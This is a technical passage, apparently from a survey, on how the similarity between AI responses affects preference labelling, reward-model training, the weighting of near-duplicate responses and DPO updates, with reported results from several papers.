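For chatbot responses, embedding distance would have to reflect correctness as well as opinion. A developer could use the same method by taking a solution to an equation, writing one version that rewords it but keeps the answer and another that keeps the wording but gets a sign wrong, and training an encoder on many such triplets. The accuracies in the table are little evidence of how well this would work, because algebra mistakes vary much more than reversals of a political opinion.

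The projection is a linear map fitted to preference votes with a Bradley–Terry loss, which makes it close to a small reward model. If a developer used the resulting distance to weight the same votes, the votes would influence their own weights. To avoid this, the developer would have to fit the projection to separate data.

### How similar people find two responses

Perhaps a distance should instead match people's sense of how different two responses are. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (November 2026) tested automatic measures against human ratings of 90 pairs of chatbot responses. Three annotators from a pool of eight rated each pair from 1 to 5 for similarity overall, in meaning and in form. Their agreement was 0.606 for form but only 0.329 for meaning.

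The table shows how four measures correlated with the annotators' average rating of meaning. BLEU and ROUGE-L count shared sequences of words. Sentence matching uses the same embedding model as the first row to match each sentence with the most similar sentence in the other response, then averages the similarities.

| Measure | Correlation with rated similarity of meaning |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole response | 0.417 |
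| Sentence matching | 0.606 |
| BLEU | 0.538 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.525 |

(The two figures of 0.606 are unrelated. One is agreement between people about form, and the other is a correlation between a measure and people's ratings of meaning.)

A whole-response embedding therefore did no better than counting shared words, and apparently somewhat worse. With 90 pairs, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so the ranking is tentative. The ratings are also noisy. Two annotators' ratings of meaning correlated at 0.445 on average, so even a perfect measure could correlate at only about 0.84 with the average of three annotators' ratings. Embedding similarity did not correlate significantly with rated form (0.140), whereas checking whether both responses used lists had a correlation of 0.590.

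When annotators saw a pair again with the order reversed, they gave the same rating for meaning 19 times out of 24 and were never more than a point off. Since individuals were this consistent, the low agreement between them seems to come from their having different standards for what counts as the same meaning. *Aligned Machine* (2026) found even less agreement when people judged which of two pairs of items was more alike. For comparisons with two annotators, kappa was 0.056, barely above chance. Without a shared human standard, an automatic measure has no single distance to match.

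Similarity of meaning also doesn't measure how much a difference matters. In one pair from the study, both responses define a linear graph, a chain of points joined in a row. One defines it correctly, but the other requires every point to have two neighbours, which is false for the ends of the chain in its own example. The embedding similarity was 0.85, and annotators rated the similarity of meaning at 3 out of 5. In an earlier study, 25 people rated the quality of the same two responses, and the response with the false definition scored higher, 3.92 against 3.20.

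More specialised measures can come closer to human judgment. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) used GPT-5 to extract the themes, actions and outcomes of stories, then compared their embeddings. This method agreed with people 82% of the time about which stories were more alike. It works because someone decided in advance which components of a story count.

Robotics researchers have tried to learn which differences matter from people's similarity judgments. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed people three robot movements and asked which two were most similar. They trained an embedding on the answers, then used it to learn individual users' preferences. This helped in simulation, where the simulated person knew exactly which features mattered. With real users the gain was significant but much smaller, and some users said they had struggled to weigh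 one feature against another. Judging similarity can require a person to decide whether closeness to a laptop matters more than the angle of a cup, which is already something like a preference.

### Four measures and what they miss

An entailment test uses a model to classify whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The table compares this test with edit distance, cosine similarity and the gap between a reward model's scores.

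| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | Every changed character, including a lost minus sign | Whether the change matters. It also rates the two sentences about Paris as far apart |
| Cosine similarity | Changes of topic and broad content | Many negations, digits and signs, especially in long texts, and most differences in layout |
| Entailment test | Contradictions, such as "withhold" and "administer" | How much a contradiction matters, and differences between texts that make no claims, such as poems |
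| Reward-model score gap | Which response is better according to the model, and by how much | Errors that the model hasn't learned to recognise |

An entailment test may be unreliable for near-duplicates, although in principle it suits them because it should accept harmless rewording and flag a reversed instruction. Frias tried an entailment model that separated faithful rewrites from altered ones with a score of 0.831 on one collection (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) but only 0.533 on a second, separately written collection. The second result has a confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.71, so it is weak evidence either way.

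For programs and mathematics, a developer can often avoid text measures. Running the correct and faulty prime-factor programs on one input reveals the fault, and comparing final answers does the same for the two solutions of 3x + 12 = 3.

The score gap is the only measure in the table meant to estimate the utility gap. But weighting pairs by it would pass the old reward model's blind spots on to the new one. If the old model scores 165°F and 156°F alike, that pair will get little weight.

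### Whether reward models score paraphrases alike

A score gap is also unreliable if it changes when only the wording does. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested this by having a language model paraphrase the prompts and responses in RewardBench. A good reward model should still rank the better response first. Wu and colleagues trained one model in the ordinary way on HelpSteer2 ratings and two others that also saw paraphrases of the responses. One of these treated each paraphrase as an extra example with the same rating. The other had a penalty added to its loss:

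α × ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )²

where y′ is the paraphrase of y and α = 10. The penalty pulls the two scores together, which amounts to imposing a cap of zero on the gap between texts assumed to mean the same. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the test was paraphrased.

| Type of test pair | Ordinary training | Paraphrases as extra data | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
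| Chat | 5.0 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Harder chat | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Safety | 11.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 |

The penalty looks very effective for chat and safety, but the penalised model also started with lower accuracy on the original wording (90.5% against 93.6% for chat, for example). Subtracting each model's loss from its original accuracy gives a rough accuracy on the paraphrased pairs. By this estimate, the penalised model is about half a point better than the ordinary one for chat, two points better for safety and four points worse for harder chat. Wu and colleagues also report a practical benefit. When each model picked the best of many responses, an AI judge preferred the penalised model's picks in up to 59% of cases.

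Ranking accuracy understates the problem because scores can shift a great deal without changing the order. Wu and colleagues found such shifts in leading reward models under several of their alterations. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) avoids rankings and counts how often the same robot movement gets a failing score under one wording of the goal and a passing score under another.

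A developer using score gaps can estimate this noise by scoring several paraphrases of the same response. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap between two responses has a standard deviation of about 0.42 from wording alone. A predicted gap of 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% preference under Bradley–Terry, would then be indistinguishable from zero. Averaging over paraphrases would reduce the noise if the paraphrases are equivalent. If one of them swaps two digits, averaging hides the error, and a penalty like Wu and colleagues' would train the model to score the wrong version much like the correct one.

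### A test for any proposed distance

Before letting any distance measure affect training, a developer can check whether distance predicts stated preference strength or rater agreement within a single task, using pairs that were not used to choose the measure.

The restriction to one task matters because pooling tasks can create a relationship that exists in none of them. Suppose pairs of math solutions are typically close (0.1) and get strong grades, while pairs of poems are distant (0.6) and get weak ones. In the pooled data, closeness predicts a strong preference, even if distance is unrelated to preference strength within either task.

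To estimate how much the difference between two outputs matters, it is better to test whether embedding distance predicts stated preference strength than whether it predicts agreement, because agreement also depends on how hard the comparison is. If close pairs get weaker grades, distance carries some information about how much the difference matters. If close pairs also produce more agreement than distant pairs with the same grade, similarity is probably making comparisons easier. Weaker preferences would lower agreement on close pairs while easier comparisons would raise it, so a developer who looked only at agreement could find no net effect and wrongly conclude that distance is irrelevant.

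Blair and colleagues ran a version of this test for statements. Using three surveys in which people had rated statements from 0 to 6, the researchers correlated each rating with the statement's similarity to the rater's own writing, excluding anything the rater had written about that statement.

| Survey | Original encoder | Retrained | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, first group | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
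| Abortion, second group | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Personalised chatbots | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

For pairs of responses, the equivalent measure is the correlation between their embedding distance and the size of the preference grade, regardless of which response the grade favours. Published correlations are hard to find, although NVIDIA's graded datasets are large enough to calculate them. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 requires about 800 pairs. To justify its extra computation, embedding distance should also predict the size of the grade better than difference in length or edit distance.

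The held-out pairs should come from a different source, not just a different random sample. Frias fitted a rule that combined cosine similarity with word overlap, then tested it unchanged on two other collections of texts. With both types of case weighted equally, the rule classified 75% of cases correctly in the first collection and 53% in the second, which came from a separate writing session. The relationship between wording and meaning differed between the two collections.

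An embedding distance that matches preference grades on average can still be wrong about the pairs where errors do the most harm. Suppose the closest tenth of a dataset has 1,000 pairs, of which 950 are graded "slightly better" and 50 "much better". The average grade there is only 1.1, so distance appears to predict the grades very well. But giving the whole group a tenth of the usual weight would also remove nine tenths of the training signal from the 50 "much better" pairs. The developer should therefore compute a correlation and also count the strong grades among the closest pairs.

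That count will be too low if annotators overlook errors, as they did with the chicken. To correct for this, the developer can plant known errors in some responses and harmless rewordings in others, then measure how far each edited response is from its original. If the responses with errors are as close to their originals as the reworded ones are, the developer can't safely use distance to decide which labels to discount.

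## Choosing pairs and discounting near-copies in a dataset

Developers can use the similarity of two responses even if it doesn't indicate how strong a preference is. Before annotation, they can use it to choose which two responses to show annotators. During training, they can use it to keep one answer from having too much influence just because the dataset contains many near-copies of it.

### Which two responses to label

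Eight responses to one prompt form 28 possible pairs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats choosing which of these pairs to label as an experimental design problem, because responses are cheap to generate and human labels are expensive.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *REAL*, choose by embedding similarity. They run each response through the language model they are about to train and average its final-layer vectors over all the tokens. They leave out the prompt because the embeddings of prompt and response together shifted during DPO training, while those of responses alone hardly moved. The developer therefore has to choose the pairs only once. For each prompt, they form four kinds of pair:

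- **Hard:** the two responses with the highest cosine similarity.
- **Easy:** the two with the lowest.
- **Centroid:** the k-means algorithm divides the responses into two clusters, and the pair consists of the response nearest the centre of each.
- **Random:** any two responses.

They tested these choices on SHP2, a dataset of Reddit posts and comments in which readers' votes serve as the labels. Most posts had three comments. The table shows the average implied reward gap between preferred and rejected comments on held-out posts, after DPO training on each kind of pair:

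| Model | Hard | Random | Easy | Centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) | 0.78 | 1.18 | 1.22 | 1.41 |
| Pythia (2.8 billion) | 1.88 | 2.23 | 2.33 | 2.54 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 2.85 | 3.18 | 3.28 | 3.65 |

Avoiding the most similar pair seems to matter more than finding the most dissimilar one. Random pairs beat hard pairs by 0.33 to 0.40, but easy pairs beat random pairs by at most 0.10. The centroid results fit this reading. With three comments, k-means normally groups the two closest, which are equally far from the centre between them. The centroid pair is then the third comment plus either of those two, so it is not the most similar pair, but it may not be the most dissimilar either.

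A larger implied gap can mean that the model ranks more pairs correctly, or only that it has become more confident. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare each trained model's answers to 100 posts with the pre-DPO model's answers. Centroid training had the highest win rate, and training on easy pairs had the highest loss rate.

In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset, each prompt has only one pair, so there was nothing to choose between within a prompt. The researchers instead ranked all the pairs by similarity and trained on the more similar half, the less similar half or a random half. The win rates below are against the model before DPO, on 100 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge:

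| Test | Model | Similar half | Random half | Dissimilar half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Phi-1.5 | 53% | 54% | 55% |
| Harmlessness | Pythia | 65% | 64% | 69% |
| Harmlessness | Llama 2 | 66% | 67% | 72% |
| Helpfulness | Phi-1.5 | 72% | 71% | 76% |
| Helpfulness | Pythia | 66% | 71% | 72% |
| Helpfulness | Llama 2 | 78% | 76% | 80% |

The dissimilar half had the highest win rate in every row, averaging 3.5 points above the random half, while the similar half did about as well as the random one. Each win rate has a standard error of more than four points, or a 90% margin of about seven points (the paper prints 0.0074, apparently by mistake). So dissimilar pairs probably help modestly, and the win rates show little sign that similar pairs do harm. The paper's headline saving of up to 65% of annotators' work comes from the implied gaps, not from these win rates.

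### Sharper boundaries and worse labels

Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off. Similar pairs should help a model learn a precise boundary between good and bad responses. If two solutions differ only in a minus sign, the label can teach the model only about the sign. If the wrong solution is also shorter and has no headings, the model may learn to favor length and headings. But annotators are more likely to mislabel similar pairs.

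Suppose a reward model gives both responses in a pair the same score. A label then pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.5, in the right direction if the label is correct and in the wrong direction if it isn't. If annotators are right 90% of the time, the average push in the right direction is 0.4. If they are right 60% of the time, it is 0.1, so a correct label on such a pair would have to improve the model four times as much to make up for the errors.

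The evidence that similar pairs had worse labels is indirect. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel 200 pairs sampled from each subset, and it agreed with the original labels more often on dissimilar pairs. No human annotators checked the labels, so a disagreement could be an annotator's error, GPT-4's error or a difference in taste. GPT-4 also judged the win rates, so a subset whose labels happened to match its preferences would do well in that test even if the human labels in the other subsets were equally sound.

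### Comparing answers to different prompts

If all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, no pair will have a clear winner. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, suggest comparing responses to different prompts. An annotator might see a reply to a medical question and a reply to a request for a poem, and decide which one answers its own prompt better. A reward model can learn from this label because it scores each response together with its prompt. Ordinary DPO can't use the label directly, since the term c(x) in the implied reward cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt.

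Some prompts get better responses than others, which widens the average utility gap between responses to different prompts. Suppose utilities vary around each prompt's average with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the averages vary with a standard deviation of 1. Under Bradley–Terry, a label would favour the better response 58% of the time within a prompt and 73% of the time across prompts. If utilities within a prompt varied with a standard deviation of 1 instead, the figures would be 73% and 78%. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of distributions, cross-prompt labels are on average at least as accurate as within-prompt labels if accuracy depends only on the utility gap.

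In their experiments, an existing reward model with added noise supplied the preference labels. They judged each new reward model by the quality of the response it picked from many candidates. When they compared the two middle-ranked of ten responses to each prompt, same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt comparisons helped a great deal. When they used the best and worst of the ten instead, most of the advantage of cross-prompt comparisons disappeared. Random pairs had average quality gaps close to those of the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary datasets could benefit from cross-prompt comparisons.

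The middle-ranked pairs that the paper calls "similar" have similar scores but may differ greatly in content. For the simulated annotator, comparing a medical answer with a poem is also no harder than comparing two poems. The moderate utility model predicts that people would find it much harder. That difficulty could cancel the gain from larger score gaps, and only an experiment with human annotators could show whether it does.

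### Choosing by the quality gap

Other researchers choose pairs by the estimated gap in quality between the two responses, but they disagree about how large that gap should be. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) favour large gaps in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They generate responses with 30 language models, predict a score and an uncertainty for each, and send an AI judge a pair that could plausibly have a large gap. The resulting datasets needed as little as one sixth of the labelled data to match or beat those built with fixed selection rules.

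*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) provides a cleaner comparison because it varies only the rejected response. It generated 200 responses per prompt and used one that scored two standard deviations above the average as the preferred response. A Llama 3 model reached a win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0 when the rejected response scored two standard deviations below the average, but only 34.6% when it scored one standard deviation above. *AIR* (2025) found that score differences of 2 or 3 points worked better than smaller or larger ones, and it attributes the poor results at the extremes to noisy labels and overfitting.

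Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, report nearly the opposite. They selected the prompts whose responses had similar scores and a high average score, about a third of the UltraFeedback dataset. A Llama 3 model trained on this third with SimPO won 25.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 17.5% with the full dataset and 4.2% with the third whose scores varied most. Similar scores alone didn't produce this result, since the win rate was 8.6% when they chose at random from the prompts with similar scores, regardless of the average. On a second dataset, with human labels, the choice of subset changed the win rate by less than a percentage point.

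High quality can't fully explain the conflict either. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, the model trained on small-gap pairs was worse, even though those pairs had higher average quality. For now, a developer has to test which gap size works best for their data and model.

Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "gap". *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs with a small implied gap because these produce larger updates. But the implied gap reflects what the model has learned so far, not how much better the preferred response is. A right and a wrong solution can have a large utility gap and an implied gap of zero, which would make them an excellent pair whether the rule favors large utility gaps or small implied gaps.

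*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) finds that pairs with small score gaps slow training and give weaker results, but argues for keeping them and training on them differently. Its method prioritizes pairs with larger gaps.

### A large gap with few changes

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, put the gap and the distance into one formula. For each pair they calculate

DCRM = ( σ(gap) − 0.5 ) / ( e + p + 1 )

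The gap comes from a reward model, e is the edit distance in tokens, and p is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. Like the moderate utility model, the formula divides a gap by a distance, but it estimates how much of the difference between two responses is worth learning. In one dataset, preferred responses tended to contain more emojis, and the trained model learned to use more of them.

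Across models trained on many versions of a dataset, improvement on AlpacaEval had a correlation of −0.51 with edit distance, −0.55 with the difference in log-probability, 0.43 with the reward gap and 0.59 with DCRM, which combines the three. Choosing the pair with the highest DCRM for each prompt also improved results. For one model's own responses, it reduced the average edit distance from 434 to 356 tokens and the average reward gap from 0.042 to 0.036.

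Huang and Goyal favour small distances, while *REAL* favours large ones. Both can be right. *REAL* chooses pairs without estimating quality, so a larger distance may make a clear winner more likely. Once a reward model has estimated the quality gap, extra distance adds mostly irrelevant differences. Huang and Goyal's result, at least, is little evidence about near-duplicates, because their average edit distance never fell below about 340 tokens. Their correlations also compare whole datasets from different sources, which could differ in other ways.

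Another way to get similar pairs is to write them. *VaPR* (2025), a dataset for models that answer questions about images, makes each rejected response by editing the preferred one, so the two stay close in style and length. Whoever inserts an error knows which version contains it, which largely avoids the labelling problem in the trade-off above. The method works only for faults that someone can introduce on purpose, and the label still doesn't show how serious the fault is.

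### When one answer has many copies

Suppose a dataset has 50 lightly reworded descriptions of Parisian food and one description of Parisian art. Any food description is very different from the art description, so *REAL* would readily select the two as a pair. But the food description has 49 near-copies in the dataset, and comparisons that use those copies repeat much of the same information.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* explains how such copies can change the scores of other responses. The standard method in the paper is a Bradley–Terry fit with a small penalty on large scores. When annotators compare all pairs equally often, this method ranks responses by their average vote share against the others, a rule that voting theorists call the Borda count. Adding a copy of a response makes comparisons with that response count twice, which helps the responses that beat it and hurts those that lose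 to it.

The paper's proof uses three options and three groups of people. The options could be descriptions of Paris that emphasise romance, art or food. Of the people, 40% rank them romance, art, food; 30% rank them food, romance, art; and 30% rank them art, food, romance. Within each group, neighbouring options in the ranking differ in utility by log 10, or 2.3. Across all three groups combined, romance beats art with 64% of the votes, art beats food with 64%, and food beats romance with 55%.

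Now someone adds an exact copy of the food description. The last two columns give the Bradley–Terry scores without the penalty, relative to food:

| Description | Average vote share before | Average vote share after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 54% | 51% | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Art | 50% | 55% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Food (each copy) | 46% | 47% | 0 | 0 |

Art overtakes romance, although nobody's preferences have changed, because art beats food and the dataset now contains more food. The three groups' different tastes produce votes that Bradley–Terry can't fit, so the scores depend on which comparisons are most common, as with the rectangles.

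### The weighted likelihood

The paper's remedy gives every response y a weight w(y), which is small if other responses are close by. It then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses:

L = −Σ w(y) w(y′) P(y over y′) log σ( r(y) − r(y′) ) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²

The first sum covers every pair in both orders, P is the vote share, and λ sets the size of the penalty on large scores.

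In the example, romance and art could each have a weight of 1/3, and each of the two copies of food a weight of 1/6. The comparison between romance and art then has a weight of 1/9. The comparisons between romance and the two copies have a weight of 1/18 each, for a total of 1/9. Food as a whole counts as much as it did before the copying, and the scores return to 0.24, 0.12 and 0.

The method calculates the weights by treating the possible responses as points in a region of embedding space. A response's weight is the share of the region closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. In the paper's example, the region is a square with responses at three of its corners, which have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response near the third corner changes these weights to 0.34, 0.24 and 0.025, and the new response gets 0.395. The new response takes most of its neighbour's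 weight instead of half, but this makes little difference if people vote the same way on both.

These weights don't discount pairs of similar responses. If a prompt has only two responses, on opposite sides of the middle of the region and equally far from it, each gets a weight of one half, however close together they are.

### What the proof covers

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* calls a method robust to approximate clones if adding a close enough copy of an output changes the existing scores by an arbitrarily small amount, and if the copy and the original get nearly equal scores. It proves that the standard method isn't robust and that the weighted one is. In the proof, the upper bound on the change grows with the square root of the distance between copy and original, so halving the bound requires a copy four times closer.

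The proof assumes that the dataset gives the true vote share for every pair, and that each annotator's utilities satisfy a Lipschitz condition, so close responses must have similar value. Two solutions with opposite signs violate that condition for any useful Lipschitz constant. The weighted loss wouldn't force their scores to be similar, because each solution keeps its own votes, but it could give very little weight to the comparison between them. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that the guarantee also depends on the choice of embedding, distance measure and region. The method therefore removes the need to find duplicates, but its users must decide which responses count as close.

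The theorem also allows each response to have its own score, independent of the others. A real reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters, and the survey describes how this can break guarantees that hold for independent scores. A model that computes scores as a weighted sum of fixed embedding features can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

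To test the method with a neural network, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator with the same pattern of tastes as in the example. They used two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. One had descriptions of romance, art and food, and the other also had descriptions of restaurants, which are similar to those of food. Under the standard method, adding restaurants changed the topic with the highest average score from romance to art, as the calculation predicts. The averages stayed roughly the same under the weighted method.

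The researchers chose tastes that make copying harmful and asked for descriptions with a single focus. They acknowledge that the experiment therefore shows that the problem can occur with real text, not that it is common. Because real datasets have few votes per pair, they suggest clustering similar responses so that each cluster takes part in many comparisons.

Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so few copies can occur within a prompt. Copies across prompts, such as a stock refusal that appears thousands of times, are more likely. The paper predicts similar results for prompts and responses taken together but doesn't prove them. The embedding would then have to include the prompt, unlike the embeddings in *REAL*. An embedding of the response alone would treat the same refusal to a harmful request and to a harmless one as copies, even though it can be right for the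 first and wrong for the second.

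## How distance changes the size and direction of training updates

The distance between two responses affects training even when the developer ignores it. In an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, two pairs that the model gets equally wrong can produce updates of very different sizes, because an update's size also depends on how far apart the model's internal vectors for the two responses are. In DPO, similarity can also change the direction of an update, so that training on a preference makes the preferred response less likely.

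### Error times distance

A reward model's last step, the score layer, turns the final-layer vector h into a score:

r = w · h + k

where w is a vector of weights, k is a constant and w · h is a dot product. Write h_a for the vector of the preferred response and h_b for that of the rejected one. The constant cancels, so the score gap is

s = w · (h_a − h_b)

Training changes w by stepping against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. As s grows, the loss −log σ(s) falls at the rate 1 − σ(s). As w changes, s changes at the rate h_a − h_b. Multiplying the two rates gives

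gradient = −( 1 − σ(s) ) × (h_a − h_b)

size of gradient = ( 1 − σ(s) ) × ‖h_a − h_b‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The factor 1 − σ(s) is the prediction error, the probability that the model assigns to the wrong preference. The other factor is the distance between the final-layer vectors. If the score gap is −0.41, the model slightly favours the wrong response and the error is 0.6. A pair at a distance of 0.5 then has a gradient of size 0.3, while a pair at a distance of 5 has one of size 3.0.

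The effect on the pair's own score gap is even more unequal because it is proportional to the squared distance. A step on the score layer moves w along h_a − h_b, and the gap is the dot product of w with that same difference. One step therefore changes the distant pair's gap 100 times as much as the close pair's.

The formula for the size of the gradient is exact only at the score layer. For the whole network, Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound:

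size of gradient ≤ ( 1 − σ(s) ) × K × ‖h_a − h_b‖

where K is a constant. The bound rests on a smoothness assumption: if two responses have nearly the same final-layer vector, a small change to the network moves both vectors in nearly the same way. The effects on the two scores then almost cancel. The assumption could fail for two programs that end up with similar vectors but differ in the earlier layers, and training could then separate them faster than the bound suggests. A distant pair can also have a small gradient, since the bound sets no minimum.

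In practice, distance was a good predictor of how sensitive the score gap was to all the model's parameters. Xie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the two for gemma-2b-it, a Google model with two billion parameters. For a Llama 3.2 model with three billion, the correlation was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 later. When they grouped pairs with nearly equal errors, the more distant pairs in each group had larger gradients.

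Among the RewardBench categories, Reasoning, which includes many programs with a single fault, had the closest pairs and the smallest gradients.

### Dividing the distance out

Xie and colleagues' method, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

weight = μ / ( ‖h_a − h_b‖ + ε )

where μ is a running mean of the distances and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With a mean of 2, the two pairs above get equal updates at the score layer:

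| Distance | Error | Ordinary update | Weight | NormBT update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The parameters change by the same amount for both pairs, but the distant pair's score gap still moves ten times as far as the close pair's, instead of 100 times.

After each batch, μ becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the batch's average distance. If μ is 2 and the next batch averages 3, μ rises to 2.1. μ has to adjust because the typical distance shifts considerably during training. Putting μ in the numerator also keeps the average update about as large as before, as long as errors are unrelated to distance.

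The method treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise the model could lower its loss just by moving the two vectors apart, since a larger distance means a smaller weight.

### What NormBT gained and lost

Xie and colleagues trained two base models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in per cent:

| Base model and data | Reasoning, ordinary | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, ordinary | Average, NormBT |
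|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it, Unified-Feedback | 75.41 | 80.71 | 72.25 | 73.57 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.70 | 76.93 | 74.70 | 76.96 |
| gemma-2b-it, Skywork | 77.46 | 80.71 | 78.63 | 80.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.05 | 74.60 | 80.31 | 81.48 |

(The paper prints 75.24 as the ordinary average for Llama on Unified-Feedback, but the four category scores average 74.70.)

Reasoning improves by 3 to 8 points in every row, but results in the other categories are mixed. For gemma-2b-it on Unified-Feedback, harder chat fell from 40.35 to 39.80, Safety stayed at 77.97, and nearly all of the average gain came from Reasoning. Llama on Skywork lost 2.2 points on ordinary chat and 1.1 on Safety. Those categories contain more distant pairs, whose updates NormBT weakens.

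A repeat with five random seeds and half the Unified-Feedback data gave similar results for gemma-2b-it. The Reasoning score improved by 5.2 points (standard error 2.1) and the average by 1.5 (standard error 0.6). The other three categories changed by about half a point or less. So the effect on Reasoning is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

Losses that use annotators' grades did not produce the same improvement. On Unified-Feedback with gemma-2b-it, the ordinary loss averaged 72.25. Putting the grade inside the logistic function as a margin lowered the average to 71.23, while using it as a multiplier raised it to 72.53. Neither change removes the effect of distance on the gradient. Adding NormBT raised the two averages to 72.30 and 73.36, but NormBT without grades scored higher, at 73.57.

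The choice of distance mattered more. The table shows variants of the method, again for gemma-2b-it on Unified-Feedback:

| Weighting | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary loss) | 75.41 | 72.25 |
| Distance between the last tokens' vectors (NormBT) | 80.71 | 73.57 |
| Cosine similarity in place of Euclidean distance | 75.37 | 71.88 |
| Distance between vectors averaged over all tokens | 70.97 | 69.68 |
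| NormBT without the running mean | 65.04 | 67.78 |

The score layer takes the last token's vector as input, so the Euclidean distance between the two responses' last-token vectors is exactly the factor in its gradient. Other distances don't cancel that factor, and distances between embeddings from a separate, general-purpose model presumably wouldn't either, however well they matched people's sense of similarity. NormBT corrects for a quantity inside the reward model, so its success is not evidence that similar texts deserve more weight in general.

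A simpler explanation for the poor result without the running mean may be that removing μ changed the overall size of the updates, so the learning rate no longer suited them. Xie and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent, where the step size scales directly with the gradient size. The more common Adam optimiser largely cancels a uniform change in gradient size, but not differences between pairs in the same batch.

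Two standard techniques that limit large values or updates also did little. Normalising the final-layer vectors gave an average of 72.25, and capping the size of the gradient gave 72.25 with the tighter cap and 72.69 with the looser one. The paper prints identical scores in all four categories for normalisation and the tighter cap, so one of those rows may be a copying error. Capping shrinks unusually large gradients but doesn't increase a close pair's contribution within a batch.

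Xie and colleagues also used the gemma-2b-it models to pick the best of up to 402 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. A larger reward model scored NormBT's picks higher than the ordinary model's. The larger model was trained on the full Unified-Feedback dataset, which was also the source of the tested models' training data, so its scores were not an independent check.

In every near-duplicate pair in RewardBench, the small difference matters. The benchmark has no pairs of equally good paraphrases, so a reward model could score "Paris is the capital of France" far above "The capital of France is Paris" without losing points.

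### How DPO can lower both probabilities

A reward model's scores for two responses can both fall without harm because only the gap between them matters. DPO's loss also depends only on a gap, but the values that can fall are the language model's own log-probabilities. With β at 0.1, the implied gap is 0.4 if the preferred response's log-probability rises by 3 and the rejected one's falls by 1, and it is also 0.4 if they fall by 6 and 10 respectively. The loss is the same, but in the second case the preferred response becomes about 400 times less likely. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) accordingly warns that ranking more pairs correctly does not show that a model writes better responses.

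Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". Probabilities must sum to one, so any probability the preferred and rejected responses lose goes to other responses. This is harmless if those responses are just as good, such as rewordings of the preferred response, but they can be much worse.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give a short derivation of when it happens. Let g_a be the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises the log-probability of the preferred response fastest, and g_b the same for the rejected response. A DPO step moves the parameters along g_a − g_b. For a small step, the log-probabilities change by approximately

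preferred: C × ( ‖g_a‖² − g_a · g_b )

rejected: C × ( g_a · g_b − ‖g_b‖² )

where C is a positive number that depends on the learning rate, β and the current error. If g_a and g_b point in similar directions, raising one response also raises the other, and pushing the rejected response down drags the preferred one with it. The table sets C and the length of g_a to 1:

| Length of g_b | Cosine between g_a and g_b | Preferred response | Rejected response | Change in the difference |
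|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.2 | +0.70 | −1.95 | +2.65 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.35 | −0.90 | +0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | +0.37 | +0.14 | +0.23 |

The loss falls in every row because the difference moves in the right direction. Only in the top row does the preferred response become more likely and the rejected one less likely. In the middle row both become less likely, and in the bottom row both become more likely, which would be a problem if the rejected response were dangerous.

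Similarity alone therefore can't lower the preferred response's probability. The rejected response's gradient must also be longer than the preferred response's, since the dot product of two vectors of equal length can't exceed the square of that length. Yuan and colleagues often found this imbalance in practice. They also show, in simplified settings, that the gradients of two responses have a larger dot product when the responses share more tokens.

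Exact duplicates are harmless, because g_a and g_b are then identical and the step is zero. More generally, the difference changes by C × ‖g_a − g_b‖², so DPO, like an ordinary reward model, changes it slowly when g_a and g_b are close.

### From "No" to "Yes"

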